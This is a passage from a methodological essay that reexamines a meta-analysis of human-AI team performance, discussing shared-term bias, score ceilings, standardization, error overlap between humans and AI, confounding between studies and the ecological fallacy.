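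If shared-term bias explained much of the augmentation pattern, the difference between the AI-stronger and human-stronger groups should be smaller in within-subject experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately, so their published results do not include this comparison.

The example with three equal accuracies is a worst case, because noise rarely puts the wrong partner ahead when the true gap is large. Suppose instead that true gaps vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 10 points around zero. A standard error of 3 points in the human-alone score then raises average augmentation by only 0.7 points in one group and lowers it by 0.7 in the other. This creates a spurious difference of 1.4 points, or 0.1 standard deviations if scores have a standard deviation of 14. With 100 people per condition, the spurious difference would be about 0.02 standard deviations.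 The meta-analysis found a difference in augmentation of about a third of a standard deviation, so this bias could explain some of it, mostly in small between-subject experiments, but probably not most of it. The difference in synergy was a full standard deviation, or 14 points on this scale, far more than noise of this size could produce.

### The same problem in medical trials

Medical researchers encountered this bias when they asked whether treatments work better for patients at higher risk. A natural way to test this is to compare each trial's treatment effect with the event rate in its control group, such as the share of untreated patients who died. The treatment effect is calculated partly from that same event rate, so if many control patients die by chance, the underlying risk and the benefit of treatment both look large.

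In 1996 Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned that such analyses can lead to seriously flawed conclusions. They found that plotting the event rate in the treated group against the rate in the control group, the equivalent of plotting team scores against human-alone scores, is still biased in most circumstances. They preferred to relate the treatment effect to patient characteristics measured at the start of each trial. Human-AI experiments could similarly use participants' years of experience, or their accuracy on a separate practice set, which also works for individuals.

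Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021) report in *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* that the bias can produce a correlation as strong as −0.71 between the observed risk and the apparent effect, even if no treatment has any effect. They found this error in 5 of 81 medical reviews that used meta-regression, and note that researchers rarely use the available corrections.

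Sharp and Thompson (2000), in *Analysing the relationship between treatment effect and underlying risk in meta-analysis*, compared three such approaches. These approaches treat each trial's true risk as unknown and estimate how the true effect depends on it, allowing for the error in both. The version they developed further can also adjust for other differences between trials and estimate the level of risk at which a treatment turns from helpful to harmful. A similar model for human-AI teams could estimate how large the AI's lead must be before synergy turns negative. In the toy model, this happened at a lead of 5.3 points.

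No reviewer raised shared-term bias in the comments that Nature Human Behaviour published. In medical research, Glasziou and Sanders (2002) advise analysts to check for this kind of problem by separating artefacts of study design from true causes of variation before applying a pooled result to particular people.

### Ceilings and standard deviations

A score can't exceed 100%, and this limit affects the two outcomes differently. Augmentation, the team's gain over the human alone, can be at most 100 minus the human's score. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a team can gain up to 30 points over people who score 70% alone, but only 10 over people who score 90%. The limit therefore tends to make augmentation smaller where the human is stronger, which is the pattern the meta-analysis found.

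The room for synergy depends only on the better partner's accuracy. If one partner scores 70 out of 100 and the other scores 80, the team can beat the better partner by at most 20 points, whichever partner that is. A ceiling therefore creates a difference in synergy only if the better partner tends to be more accurate in one group than in the other. A ceiling also can't explain by itself why a team does worse than its better partner. On right-or-wrong questions, a team can do worse than the AI only if people reject some of its correct advice.

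Vaccaro and colleagues note that improvements usually become harder near 100%, and suggest a non-linear scale for such cases. Raising accuracy from 70% to 75% removes one error in six, while raising it from 90% to 95% removes half the errors, though both are gains of five percentage points. Measuring error reduction instead could therefore change which teams appear to benefit most.

Standardizing raises a further problem, because Hedges' g divides each difference by the spread of scores among participants, and the AI alone has no participants. The supplement to the meta-analysis defines the AI's standard deviation with the same formula as for people, as the variation in its score from one participant to the next. That variation is zero if everyone sees the same cases and advice. If participants see different random cases, it reflects only chance differences in the cases they saw. The supplement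 does not specify how the analysts combined the AI's standard deviation with the team's to compute g.

Pooling the standard deviations of the team and the baseline in the usual way would make effect sizes look larger when the AI is the baseline. If the team's standard deviation is 14 and the AI's is zero, the pooled value for groups of equal size is 9.9. A given difference between the team and the AI would then produce an effect size 41% larger than the same difference between the team and a human group with a standard deviation of 14.

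The distortion grows when people rely heavily on the AI, because team scores then vary less. Suppose a team scores 7 points above the human and 3 points below the AI, and the standard deviations are 14 for the human, 4 for the team and zero for the AI. Before the small-sample correction, augmentation is 0.68 and synergy is −1.06, so the 3-point loss looks bigger than the 7-point gain. Synergy uses the AI as its baseline only where the AI is stronger, so this would exaggerate losses there without changing gains where the human is stronger.

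In the supplement, the variance of the true effects is 4.25 when the baseline is the AI alone and only 0.40 when it is the human alone, which fits this account. But the toy model produces a similar contrast without any standardizing. If w is 0.75 and only the accuracy gap varies between experiments, the difference between team and AI varies three times as widely as the difference between team and human, so its variance is nine times as large. The supplement's figures are therefore consistent with both explanations.

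Dividing a result by a standard deviation changes its size but not its sign. Vaccaro and colleagues also plotted the 315 results from decision tasks scored on accuracy, and found a large proportion of losses where the AI was more accurate and a large proportion of gains where the human was. The choice of standard deviation therefore does not affect the direction of the synergy pattern, but it might affect the size of the difference between the groups, which is one standard deviation. Repeating the analysis in percentage points, or dividing every difference by the human-alone standard deviation, would show how large that effect is.

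## When can a team beat its stronger member?

If a human is right 80% of the time and an AI 70%, how well they could do together depends on those accuracies, how much their errors overlap, and how the team settles disagreements.

### One hundred cases

If a human alone gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI alone gets 70 right, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 56 (80% of 70), only the human on 24, only the AI on 14, and neither on 6. They disagree on the 38 questions that only one of them gets right, and a team that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would score 94.

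Other degrees of overlap are possible with the same two accuracies:

| Error overlap | Both right | Only human | Only AI | Neither | Perfect selection | Disagreements to settle correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right only where the human is | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Cannot beat 80 |
| Error correlation of 0.4 | 63 | 17 | 7 | 13 | 87 | More than 71% |
| Independent errors | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 94 | More than 63% |
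| Never wrong together | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 | More than 60% |

A team that always picks the right answer when only one member has it scores the stronger member's total plus every case that only the weaker member gets right. The top row has no such cases, so synergy is impossible however well the person judges advice. If errors are independent, the team must resolve more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly to beat the human. Choosing by coin toss would resolve 19 correctly on average, for a score of 75.

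Perfect selection sets the upper limit on performance only for teams that choose between their two members' answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team with more than two options may settle on one that neither member proposed, and that a team estimating a number may average the members' estimates.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) counted the same outcomes on 3,957 real questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three people, deciding by plurality vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the language model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% and only the model on 15.5%, so a team that always chose the correct answer when either had it would reach 78.0%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their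 errors were independent. The room for improvement was large partly because the researchers chose tasks on which both humans and models make mistakes.

To beat the AI alone, a selection rule had to choose correctly in about 55% of the cases where only the human or only the AI was right. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules based mostly on how confident the human and the AI each were, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the team's stronger member.

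Seeing the AI's suggestions may also increase the overlap between human and AI errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, but committees whose members had seen three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time. On questions that Sonnet got right, seeing the answers was associated with a gain of 7.3 percentage points, which offset most of the loss and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The comparison is observational, so the suggestions may not be the whole cause. If they are, a ceiling calculated from unaided answers is too high for people who see the advice before making up their minds.

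### Who settles the disagreements

Now swap the accuracies, so that the human gets 70 right and the AI 80. With independent errors, perfect selection still reaches 94, and the team still has to settle more than 24 of 38 disagreements correctly. The difference lies in what a given habit achieves:

| What the person does in disagreements | Human 80, AI 70 | Human 70, AI 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 80 | 70 |
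| Always takes the AI's answer | 70 | 80 |
| Favors their own: keeps it in 90% of cases where it is right, switches in 35% where the AI is right | 82.5 | 77 |
| Favors the AI's: keeps their own in 35% of cases where it is right, switches in 90% where the AI is right | 77 | 82.5 |

A person who never switches settles 24 disagreements correctly when they are the stronger member, but only 14 when the AI is stronger. The people in the last two rows are equally discerning, since each adopts the AI's answer 25 percentage points more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Yet their teams beat both members only when the person favors the stronger member's answers. As in the weighted-average model, the asymmetry comes from who decides and how.

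*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that people with a more accurate AI can improve simply by always following it. In the second row, this rule yields 10 points of augmentation and no synergy.

### Conditions for beating both members

Donahue and colleagues derived a general condition, assuming as before that the team's error on each type of case lies between the human's and the algorithm's. If one member is at least as good as the other on every type, the team cannot beat both. Otherwise, when the algorithm is better on average, the team beats both exactly when

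accuracy gap × average weight on the human < covariance of (weight on the human, algorithm's error − human's error)

The left side is the performance the team loses by giving weight to the weaker member. The covariance on the right is large when the person relies on themselves mainly on cases where the algorithm does worse than they do. The team's synergy is the right side minus the left.

In the imaginary medical teams, the doctor's average error is 0.25 grades larger than the algorithm's, and the average weight on the doctor is one half. With zero covariance, the team's average error would therefore be 0.125 grades larger than the algorithm's. The team with an average error of 0.53 has a covariance of 0.10, so its error is still 0.025 larger than the algorithm's. The team with an average error of 0.45 has a covariance of 0.175, so its error is 0.05 smaller than the algorithm's.

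A team can beat its stronger member even when the members' errors are correlated. In another of their examples, the doctor's errors on two types of record are 1.48 and 0.02, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on the first type, perhaps because those records are harder, but the algorithm does much better than the doctor on the first type and much worse on the second. The team again averages 0.45.

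Donahue and colleagues proved that any team that beats both its members does no better than the human alone on at least one type of case. In the first 0.45 example, the doctor's error on one type of record is 0.35 grades when working alone and 0.46 with the algorithm's help.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used real data to study accuracy and overlap together. They had 145 people and several image classifiers sort 1,200 pictures into 16 categories, at four levels of added visual noise. They then combined the answers in pairs using a statistical model, which estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the underlying scores of a human and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

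Steyvers and colleagues compared human-machine pairs with pairs of humans and pairs of machines. The mixed pair beat both only when the difference in accuracy between the human and the machine fell within a "relatively narrow band". Lower correlation between human and machine would widen this band but not remove its limits. This comparison differs from a test of synergy, which compares the mixed pair with each member alone. It still shows why a less accurate partner can be useful, since adding a weaker machine to one person sometimes helped more than adding a second person.

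Their results also show how much the combining rule matters. On the noisiest images, a rule that used only the human's and machine's answers was right 63.6% of the time. With the same images and answers, a rule that also used both sides' confidence and corrected for each side's typical mistakes was right 74.8% of the time.

### A claimed limit on error correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make a stronger claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*. They claim that above a threshold of error correlation, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the stronger member. (This is a different group from the Guo, Wu and colleagues who proposed the 2024 framework for measuring reliance.) They assume yes-or-no questions and normally distributed evidence with equal spread, and their threshold formula is for similar members who are barely better than chance. The results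 cover only aggregation, so they do not apply to discussions that produce new answers. The paper leaves the full derivations to an extended version.

The formula gives impossible correlation thresholds at ordinary levels of accuracy. For members who are right 80% and 70% of the time, it gives 1.53, but no correlation can exceed 1, and theirs cannot exceed 0.76. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, while the accompanying explanation gives 0.8.

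The impossibility claim has a more basic problem. If two equally accurate members have jointly normal evidence, averaging that evidence removes some noise unless the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the noise still falls by 5%. The possible gain becomes tiny as the correlation rises, but it reaches zero only at a correlation of 1. Another formula in the paper, for the best possible team accuracy, gives 75% for two members who are both guessing independently, although no rule for combining their guesses could do better than 50%.

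Guo and colleagues also tested 4,000 human-AI pairs from the Steyvers image data. Pairs with correlations below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average and those above it gained 0.3, as would be expected if gains shrink gradually as overlap increases. Guo and colleagues suggest that most teams in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues failed because their correlations were above the threshold, but did not measure those correlations. Their work supports the general idea that overlap limits gains, but the specific bounds are not safe to use.

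### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose accuracy by misjudging how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag implies a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags imply 83.1%. But if the AI flags exactly the same people as the doctor, because both rely on the same test result, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes it is 83.1% is showing correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent.

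In the framework, the human and the AI each see part of a common pool of clues about an unknown number. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. A person who knows how their clues relate to the AI's and uses both optimally never does worse with the AI, since they can always ignore it. A person with correlation neglect knows their own accuracy and the AI's but counts the shared clues twice.

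The next table applies their formulas to a case with 60% overlap. The human's evidence and everyone's prior knowledge each have a strength of 1, while the strength of the AI's evidence varies. The entries are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Strength of AI's evidence | Human alone | AI alone | Team, optimal use | Team, correlation neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.492 | 0.504 |
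| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.433 |

A neglectful person does slightly worse with a weak AI than alone. With an equally strong AI, the team beats both members, and with a stronger AI, it beats the person but not the AI. If less than half of the AI's clues overlap with the human's, even a neglectful person always gains from having the AI. Above 75% overlap, in this example, a neglectful team can't beat both members, however strong the AI is. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, letting it decide alone eventually becomes the best option, unless people get better at using it.

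The bottom row looks like the average pattern in the meta-analysis where the AI was stronger. But correlation neglect alone has the same effect whichever member is human. If the human's strength is 1.5 and the AI's is 1, with the same amount of shared evidence, the neglectful team's error is again 0.433, and the team does worse than the human alone. Neglect can therefore explain why teams do worse than their stronger member, but not why this happens mainly when that member is the AI. Explaining that requires some other difference between the two cases, such as the amount of shared evidence or a preference for one's own opinion.

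Using an AI optimally also requires knowledge that people rarely have. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied what a careful person can guarantee without knowing exactly how informative the AI is. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, some cautious use of it is certain to reduce the person's average error. If the errors are positively correlated, guaranteeing a reduction requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person. These reductions are relative to the person working alone, so they do not guarantee synergy.

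### Error overlap in forecasting

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and AI errors. It was 0.963 for human experts and OpenAI's GPT-5 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. It was 0.216 for people and the smaller GPT-5-mini on 43 social science experiments, where they predicted effect sizes. Changing the prompt made the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts, which involved telling the model to be contrarian about the experiments. In that case, a cautious combination cut the average squared error of recalibrated human forecasts by about 6%.

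The error correlation of 0.963 is weaker evidence of shared thinking than it looks. A forecasting error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so two people's errors on the same question share the outcome. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, on questions where half the answers are yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96. The ForecastBench human forecasts also have an average squared error of 0.514, while always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions would give 0.25, which suggests a problem with the scale or coding of the data.

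The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models from different companies on 568 yes-or-no questions. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported among human forecasters. If the contrast holds up, asking a second AI adds less than asking a second person of similar skill. The comparison does not show how much either AI's errors overlap with a human's.

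A more direct test is to combine the forecasts and see whether accuracy improves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a combined forecast more than a stronger but redundant one. However, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures in which the best AI was more accurate than the best human, and combining their forecasts did not improve on the AI alone.

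*AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined an AI's forecasts with market prices, which pool many people's judgements. A mixture with about a third of its weight on the AI beat both on a benchmark where the market was more accurate, but on a benchmark where the AI was more accurate, the mixture did worse than the AI alone. This resembles the pattern in the meta-analysis, although here a statistical formula set the weights, rather than a person deciding whether to take advice. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but some of the asymmetry may come from the tasks and the information available, and not only from how people treat advice.

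## Is relative accuracy the cause, or a marker of other differences between studies?

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues differ in many ways besides which partner was more accurate alone. Relative accuracy was not assigned at random, so experiments with a more accurate AI may also have used different tasks, software or participants, and any of these could have lowered synergy. Relative accuracy would then be a marker that predicts synergy without causing it.

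A hospital that wants to predict how its staff will do with an AI tool can use relative accuracy even if it is only a marker. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a more accurate AI needs to know whether the AI's larger lead over its staff would itself reduce synergy. Some accounts do not clearly separate marker from cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls relative capability the "decisive moderator" in the 2024 results, and the article from MIT Sloan lists tasks in which humans outperform AI among those where combinations are most likely to succeed.

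### What else varied with synergy

Synergy also differed by type of data, form of answer, type of AI and year of publication. The table gives two categories of each from the 2024 supplement. Shallow models are simpler methods such as regression, and deep models are many-layered neural networks. The last column shows the AI's approximate lead over the human, calculated by subtracting the team's margin over the AI from the team's margin over the human.

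| Category | Effect sizes | Synergy | Team − human | Team − AI | AI's approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric data | 24 | −1.08 | 0.84 | −1.05 | 1.89 |
| Image data | 164 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Binary answer | 132 | −0.53 | 0.56 | −0.17 | 0.73 |
| Categorical answer | 180 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| Shallow model | 107 | −0.59 | 0.58 | −0.32 | 0.90 |
| Deep model | 198 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
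| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 | 0.85 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.24 |

In each pair, synergy was lower in the category where the AI was further ahead of people. People's gains from working with the AI hardly differed. They gained 0.84 with both numeric and image data, but on numeric data the AI was so far ahead that the team still performed well below the AI alone.

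Relative accuracy may be the cause, in which case numeric data show low synergy only because AI does so well on them. Alternatively, the task may cause both the AI's lead and the low synergy. If a person and a model work from the same short table of numbers, the person may have little information that the model lacks, so the AI leads and its errors are hard to correct. In a photograph, the person may recognize things that the model misses. Synergy would then depend on how much their errors overlap, and the AI's lead would only be a marker. Part of the match between relative accuracy and synergy is also arithmetic, because the AI's score is used to calculate both.

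Differences in task alone could make relative accuracy appear to matter. In an invented example, synergy is always −1.0 in 100 experiments with tables and always 0.4 in 100 experiments with images, no matter which partner is more accurate. If the AI is more accurate in 90 of the table experiments and 40 of the image experiments, average synergy is −0.57 where the AI is more accurate and 0.20 where the human is. The two groups differ by 0.77 even though relative accuracy has no effect.

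Judging by the published averages, none of the four characteristics alone could produce half of the observed difference of 1.0 between the human-stronger and AI-stronger groups in this way. If synergy depended only on the form of the answer, and the 121 human-stronger effect sizes all came from the forms with the highest synergy, that group would average about 0.13 and the AI-stronger group about −0.32, a difference of 0.45. The same calculation gives at most 0.42 for year, 0.40 for type of data and 0.28 for type of AI. These limits are rough because the calculation counts every effect size equally and ignores the uncertainty in each average. Several characteristics together could explain more, as could one that the analysts did not record.

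### Testing one characteristic at a time

A regression that includes several characteristics would show whether the contrast remains among experiments that are otherwise similar. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a separate regression for each characteristic, which can hide combined effects. For example, explanations of the AI's output made almost no difference by themselves. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without.

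The studies also differed in whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning that they learned the right answers as they went along. Berger and colleagues went back to all 74 papers and recorded this. Among experiments with explanations, synergy was 0.30 with feedback (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). Only 24 effect sizes had both explanations and feedback. No study varied feedback experimentally, so feedback could also be a marker of other differences between them.

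Berger and colleagues also fitted 12 models that each paired feedback with one of the original moderators, and the direction of the results stayed the same in all of them. These models were designed to test feedback, though, and the article does not report how much the contrast in relative accuracy changed after adding it. Each model also adjusted for only one other characteristic.

The 2024 data are public, so other researchers could fit a larger model to compare experiments with the same type of data, answer and AI, using the size of the accuracy gap instead of its direction. But a model with relative accuracy and the four characteristics in the table would need 13 coefficients, or about one for every eight experiments. Adding task type would not help, because the 34 effect sizes from creation tasks are the same 34 that have open-ended answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that some characteristics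 interact, but they had too few studies to detect interactions. A larger model also could not adjust for error overlap, because the dataset does not record it.

The 2026 update on generative AI has the same problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was mainly in decision tasks, while the two performed more alike on creation tasks. An association between relative accuracy and team performance may therefore partly reflect the type of task. They warn that separate regressions on such factors "cannot isolate their independent contributions" and call for controlled experiments. The Nature Human Behaviour reviewer who requested the correlational analysis for the 2024 paper also suggested an experiment to test the factors it identified, but the published paper doesn't include one.

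### How researchers choose cases and AI systems

Relative accuracy partly depends on researchers' choices. In a hypothetical hospital, an AI is right on 90% of X-rays. Staff alone are right on 72% of the X-rays the AI gets right and 52% of those it gets wrong. With the AI's advice, these figures become 85% and 45%. A researcher studying overreliance might select X-rays so that the AI's advice is right half the time, because an AI that is rarely wrong offers few chances to observe overreliance.

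| Cases in the experiment | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on 90% | 70 | 90 | 81 | −9 |
| AI right on 50% | 62 | 50 | 65 | +3 |

The staff, the AI and the effect of the advice on each kind of case are the same in both rows. Changing only the mix of cases makes the human more accurate than the AI and turns a loss into a gain.

Researchers can also choose the AI to suit the participants. Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose experiments are in the meta-analysis, deliberately tested an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. With a simulated AI, researchers can set the accuracy directly.

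Riedl and Weidmann (*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 2026) re-analysed the Bansal data, which cover 1,621 people across two tasks on judging the sentiment of reviews and one on logical reasoning. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. They then treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool to test whether the results would carry over to other questions of the same kind. The finding that teams did better than both people alone and the AI alone held for the two sentiment tasks but not for logical reasoning. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that synergy in this kind of experiment depends on how accurate the AI happens to be.

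The requirement to report how the AI performs alone also introduces selection. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 update met it, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these may differ systematically from the rest.

Selective publication may also affect the two groups differently. An experiment in which a weaker AI fails to help may never be published, while one in which a team falls short of a stronger AI can make an interesting paper. The 2024 augmentation results show signs of selective publication, which suggests that the gain of about 0.4 in the human-stronger group may be too high.

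### Advice and other ways of working together

Because people made the final decision in nearly all of the 2024 systems, the contrast mainly describes how people take advice. The conditions were narrow. Of the 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues coded, 283 came from systems that proposed one specific answer, and 332 came from studies with a single session. All 370 came from laboratory or online experiments rather than ordinary workplaces.

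Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work between human and AI in advance, and all three are exceptions to the pattern. In a study by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists gave feedback to an AI, which then assessed the patients. The team was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built an AI that classified an image itself when its confidence was likely to be higher than a person's, and passed the rest to people. That team was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In both studies the AI was more accurate than the people, and the team was more accurate than either.

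In the third experiment (Lai et al., 2022), people edited summaries written by an AI. Humans alone scored 5.8 out of 7 for quality, the AI alone scored 4.7, and the team scored 5.5. Three experiments are too few to establish the opposite pattern, but they show that synergy can occur when the AI is stronger and can fail to occur when the human is stronger.

Conversing with the AI may also affect team performance. In Riedl and Weidmann's main dataset, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16.

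Adding these gains to the human score puts the teams at roughly 80% and 72%. Synergy is then about 9 points with the stronger AI and 16 with the weaker one, which matches the direction of the meta-analysis, though neither team shows a loss. This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated experiments because both models answered questions from the same pool. Still, the models differ in more than accuracy, such as how well they explain answers or respond to follow-up questions.

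### What the two-way split leaves out

Synergy still varies widely within each group, with an I² of 98% when the AI is stronger and about 93% when humans are stronger. In the AI-stronger group, most of this variation is between experiments. If true effects follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen experiments from that group would differ in synergy by about 1.1 on average, slightly more than the difference of 1.0 between the two groups' averages. "Decisive" is therefore too strong a word for this moderator.

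Some of the remaining variation may come from the size of the accuracy gap. The split is based only on which partner is more accurate, so an effect of the gap's size may also look like an effect of its direction. For example, if people in the weighted-average model follow the AI in half of all disagreements and gain 4 points from choosing well, synergy is −6 points when the AI leads by 20 points and +1.5 points when the human leads by 5. If the leads were equal, synergy would be the same whichever partner was ahead.

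The supplement gives little support to the idea that the AI's leads were larger than the humans'. Using the same subtraction as before, the AI led by about 1.3 standard deviations when it was ahead, and humans led by about 1.8 when they were. These figures are rough, partly because it is unclear how the analysts handled the AI's standard deviation.

### The case for treating it as a cause

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that relative accuracy deserves more attention because it was strongly associated with synergy and few researchers had studied it. They recommend more research on relative accuracy, task type and division of labor, and less on AI explanations and confidence scores. The feedback results are a reason to doubt that explanations and confidence scores should get less attention.

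The best further evidence that relative accuracy is the cause comes from the 2026 update, where it was the strongest predictor of augmentation in an almost entirely new set of experiments. The association is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the first sample. But larger augmentation with a stronger AI is the part of the pattern that follows most directly from how the outcome is calculated, so finding it again adds little support for a causal effect on synergy.

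Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, propose one way relative accuracy could reduce synergy. A team beats the AI alone when people correct more AI errors than they introduce by rejecting its correct answers. Drawing on seven clinical case studies, they describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage can weaken human correction. To show that people have become less vigilant, researchers would need to measure the share of AI errors that people catch, because the number of corrections falls anyway when the AI makes fewer errors. Campagner and colleagues also found that teams can achieve synergy despite a bias toward the AI's advice if human and AI errors differ enough, so the AI's lead is only part of the explanation.

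Relative accuracy probably affects synergy as the weighted-average model implies. In that model, if a stronger AI improves but people rely on it no more than before, synergy falls. The comparison of GPT-4o with Llama fits this account. The 2024 data do not show how much of the difference between the two groups is explained by relative accuracy, because experiments with a stronger AI also differed in their tasks, their software and how researchers chose the cases.

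## Can a pattern across studies tell us how individuals rely on AI?

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that their 2024 result arose because people who are more accurate than an AI also know better when to trust it. This is plausible, since someone who knows birds should be quicker to notice when an AI names the wrong one. But they present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Their analysis compared studies, while the hypothesis is about how individuals use advice.

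### One interface, three tasks

Their example is the experiment with reviews and birds, which kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy constant. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) randomly assigned 225 crowdworkers to one of these tasks or to a third, identifying what a satellite image showed. They arranged a mock AI's answers so that every participant saw it get 22 of 30 cases (73%) right.

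| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |
| Satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant difference from human alone | None detected |

Vaccaro and colleagues take their example from the first two rows. The third row fits the hypothesis less well. People outperformed the AI by about 17 points on satellite images, so they should have been especially good at deciding when to trust it, yet its advice did not significantly change their accuracy (p = 0.534). Cabrera and colleagues think people had little room to improve because they were already right 90% of the time.

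In the weighted-average model, a weight on the AI of w = 0.81 and a gain from choosing well of c = 10.5 points reproduced the team scores on reviews and birds. The same values give a team score of 97% on satellite images. If people gave the AI the same weight there and the team scored about 90%, the gain from choosing well was only about 3 points, even though people had their largest lead over the AI on this task.

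The bird result also depended on warnings from the researchers. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a warning on 10 of the 30 cases, stating how often the AI was wrong on that type of case. The team scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the participants who saw warnings, since the gains over people working alone match those that Cabrera and colleagues report for that group. Without the warnings, the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task.

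On two similar species of woodpecker, the AI was right only once in five cases. People who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people working alone. As a group, participants in the bird task were more accurate than the AI, but many still followed its bad advice unless told where it was weak. Cabrera and colleagues had told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate, so participants could reasonably have believed that it was better at the task than they were.

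On the reviews, the warnings could have helped even people who knew nothing about fake reviews. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of the 5 short ones and 1 of the 5 with many exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so a person could have copied the AI on the ordinary reviews and given the opposite answer whenever a warning appeared. They would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Participants scored 69%, so lack of skill at judging reviews cannot be the only reason they did worse than the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

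Using this experiment to support a claim about accurate people has a more basic problem. The researchers assigned people to tasks at random, so the bird and review groups were similarly capable, and the bird task was easier. The comparison shows how teams differ between tasks, but not how the best and worst bird identifiers differ in their use of the same AI.

### From study averages to people, and from accuracy to reliance

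Getting from the meta-analysis to the trust hypothesis takes two inferences. The first is that if teams do better in studies where the average participant outperforms the AI, then individuals who outperform the AI should do better than those who don't. The second is that if a team scores well, the person must have been good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The supplement to the meta-analysis describes individual humans as the "primary unit of analysis", meaning only that the analysts calculated means and standard deviations across participants. A standard deviation measures how much participants differed, but it does not identify which of them gained from the AI. The phrase therefore does not show that the meta-analysis can support inferences about individuals.

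The dataset also has no measure of reliance. Even a complete list of every participant's scores would not support the second inference, as the example of Ana and Ben showed.

Reliance may also change while people work. In an exploratory analysis, Cabrera and colleagues found that people who received warnings became more accurate during the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per review and 0.3 per bird. They found no significant trend like this among people working alone. Learning to use an AI may therefore be partly separate from learning the task, and an average over the whole session does not show this change.

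### The ecological fallacy

The first inference, from group averages to individuals, risks the ecological fallacy. The classic demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which compared two ways of analysing the 1930 United States census.

Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, at 0.118. But when Robinson compared states instead of people, states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, and the correlation was −0.526.

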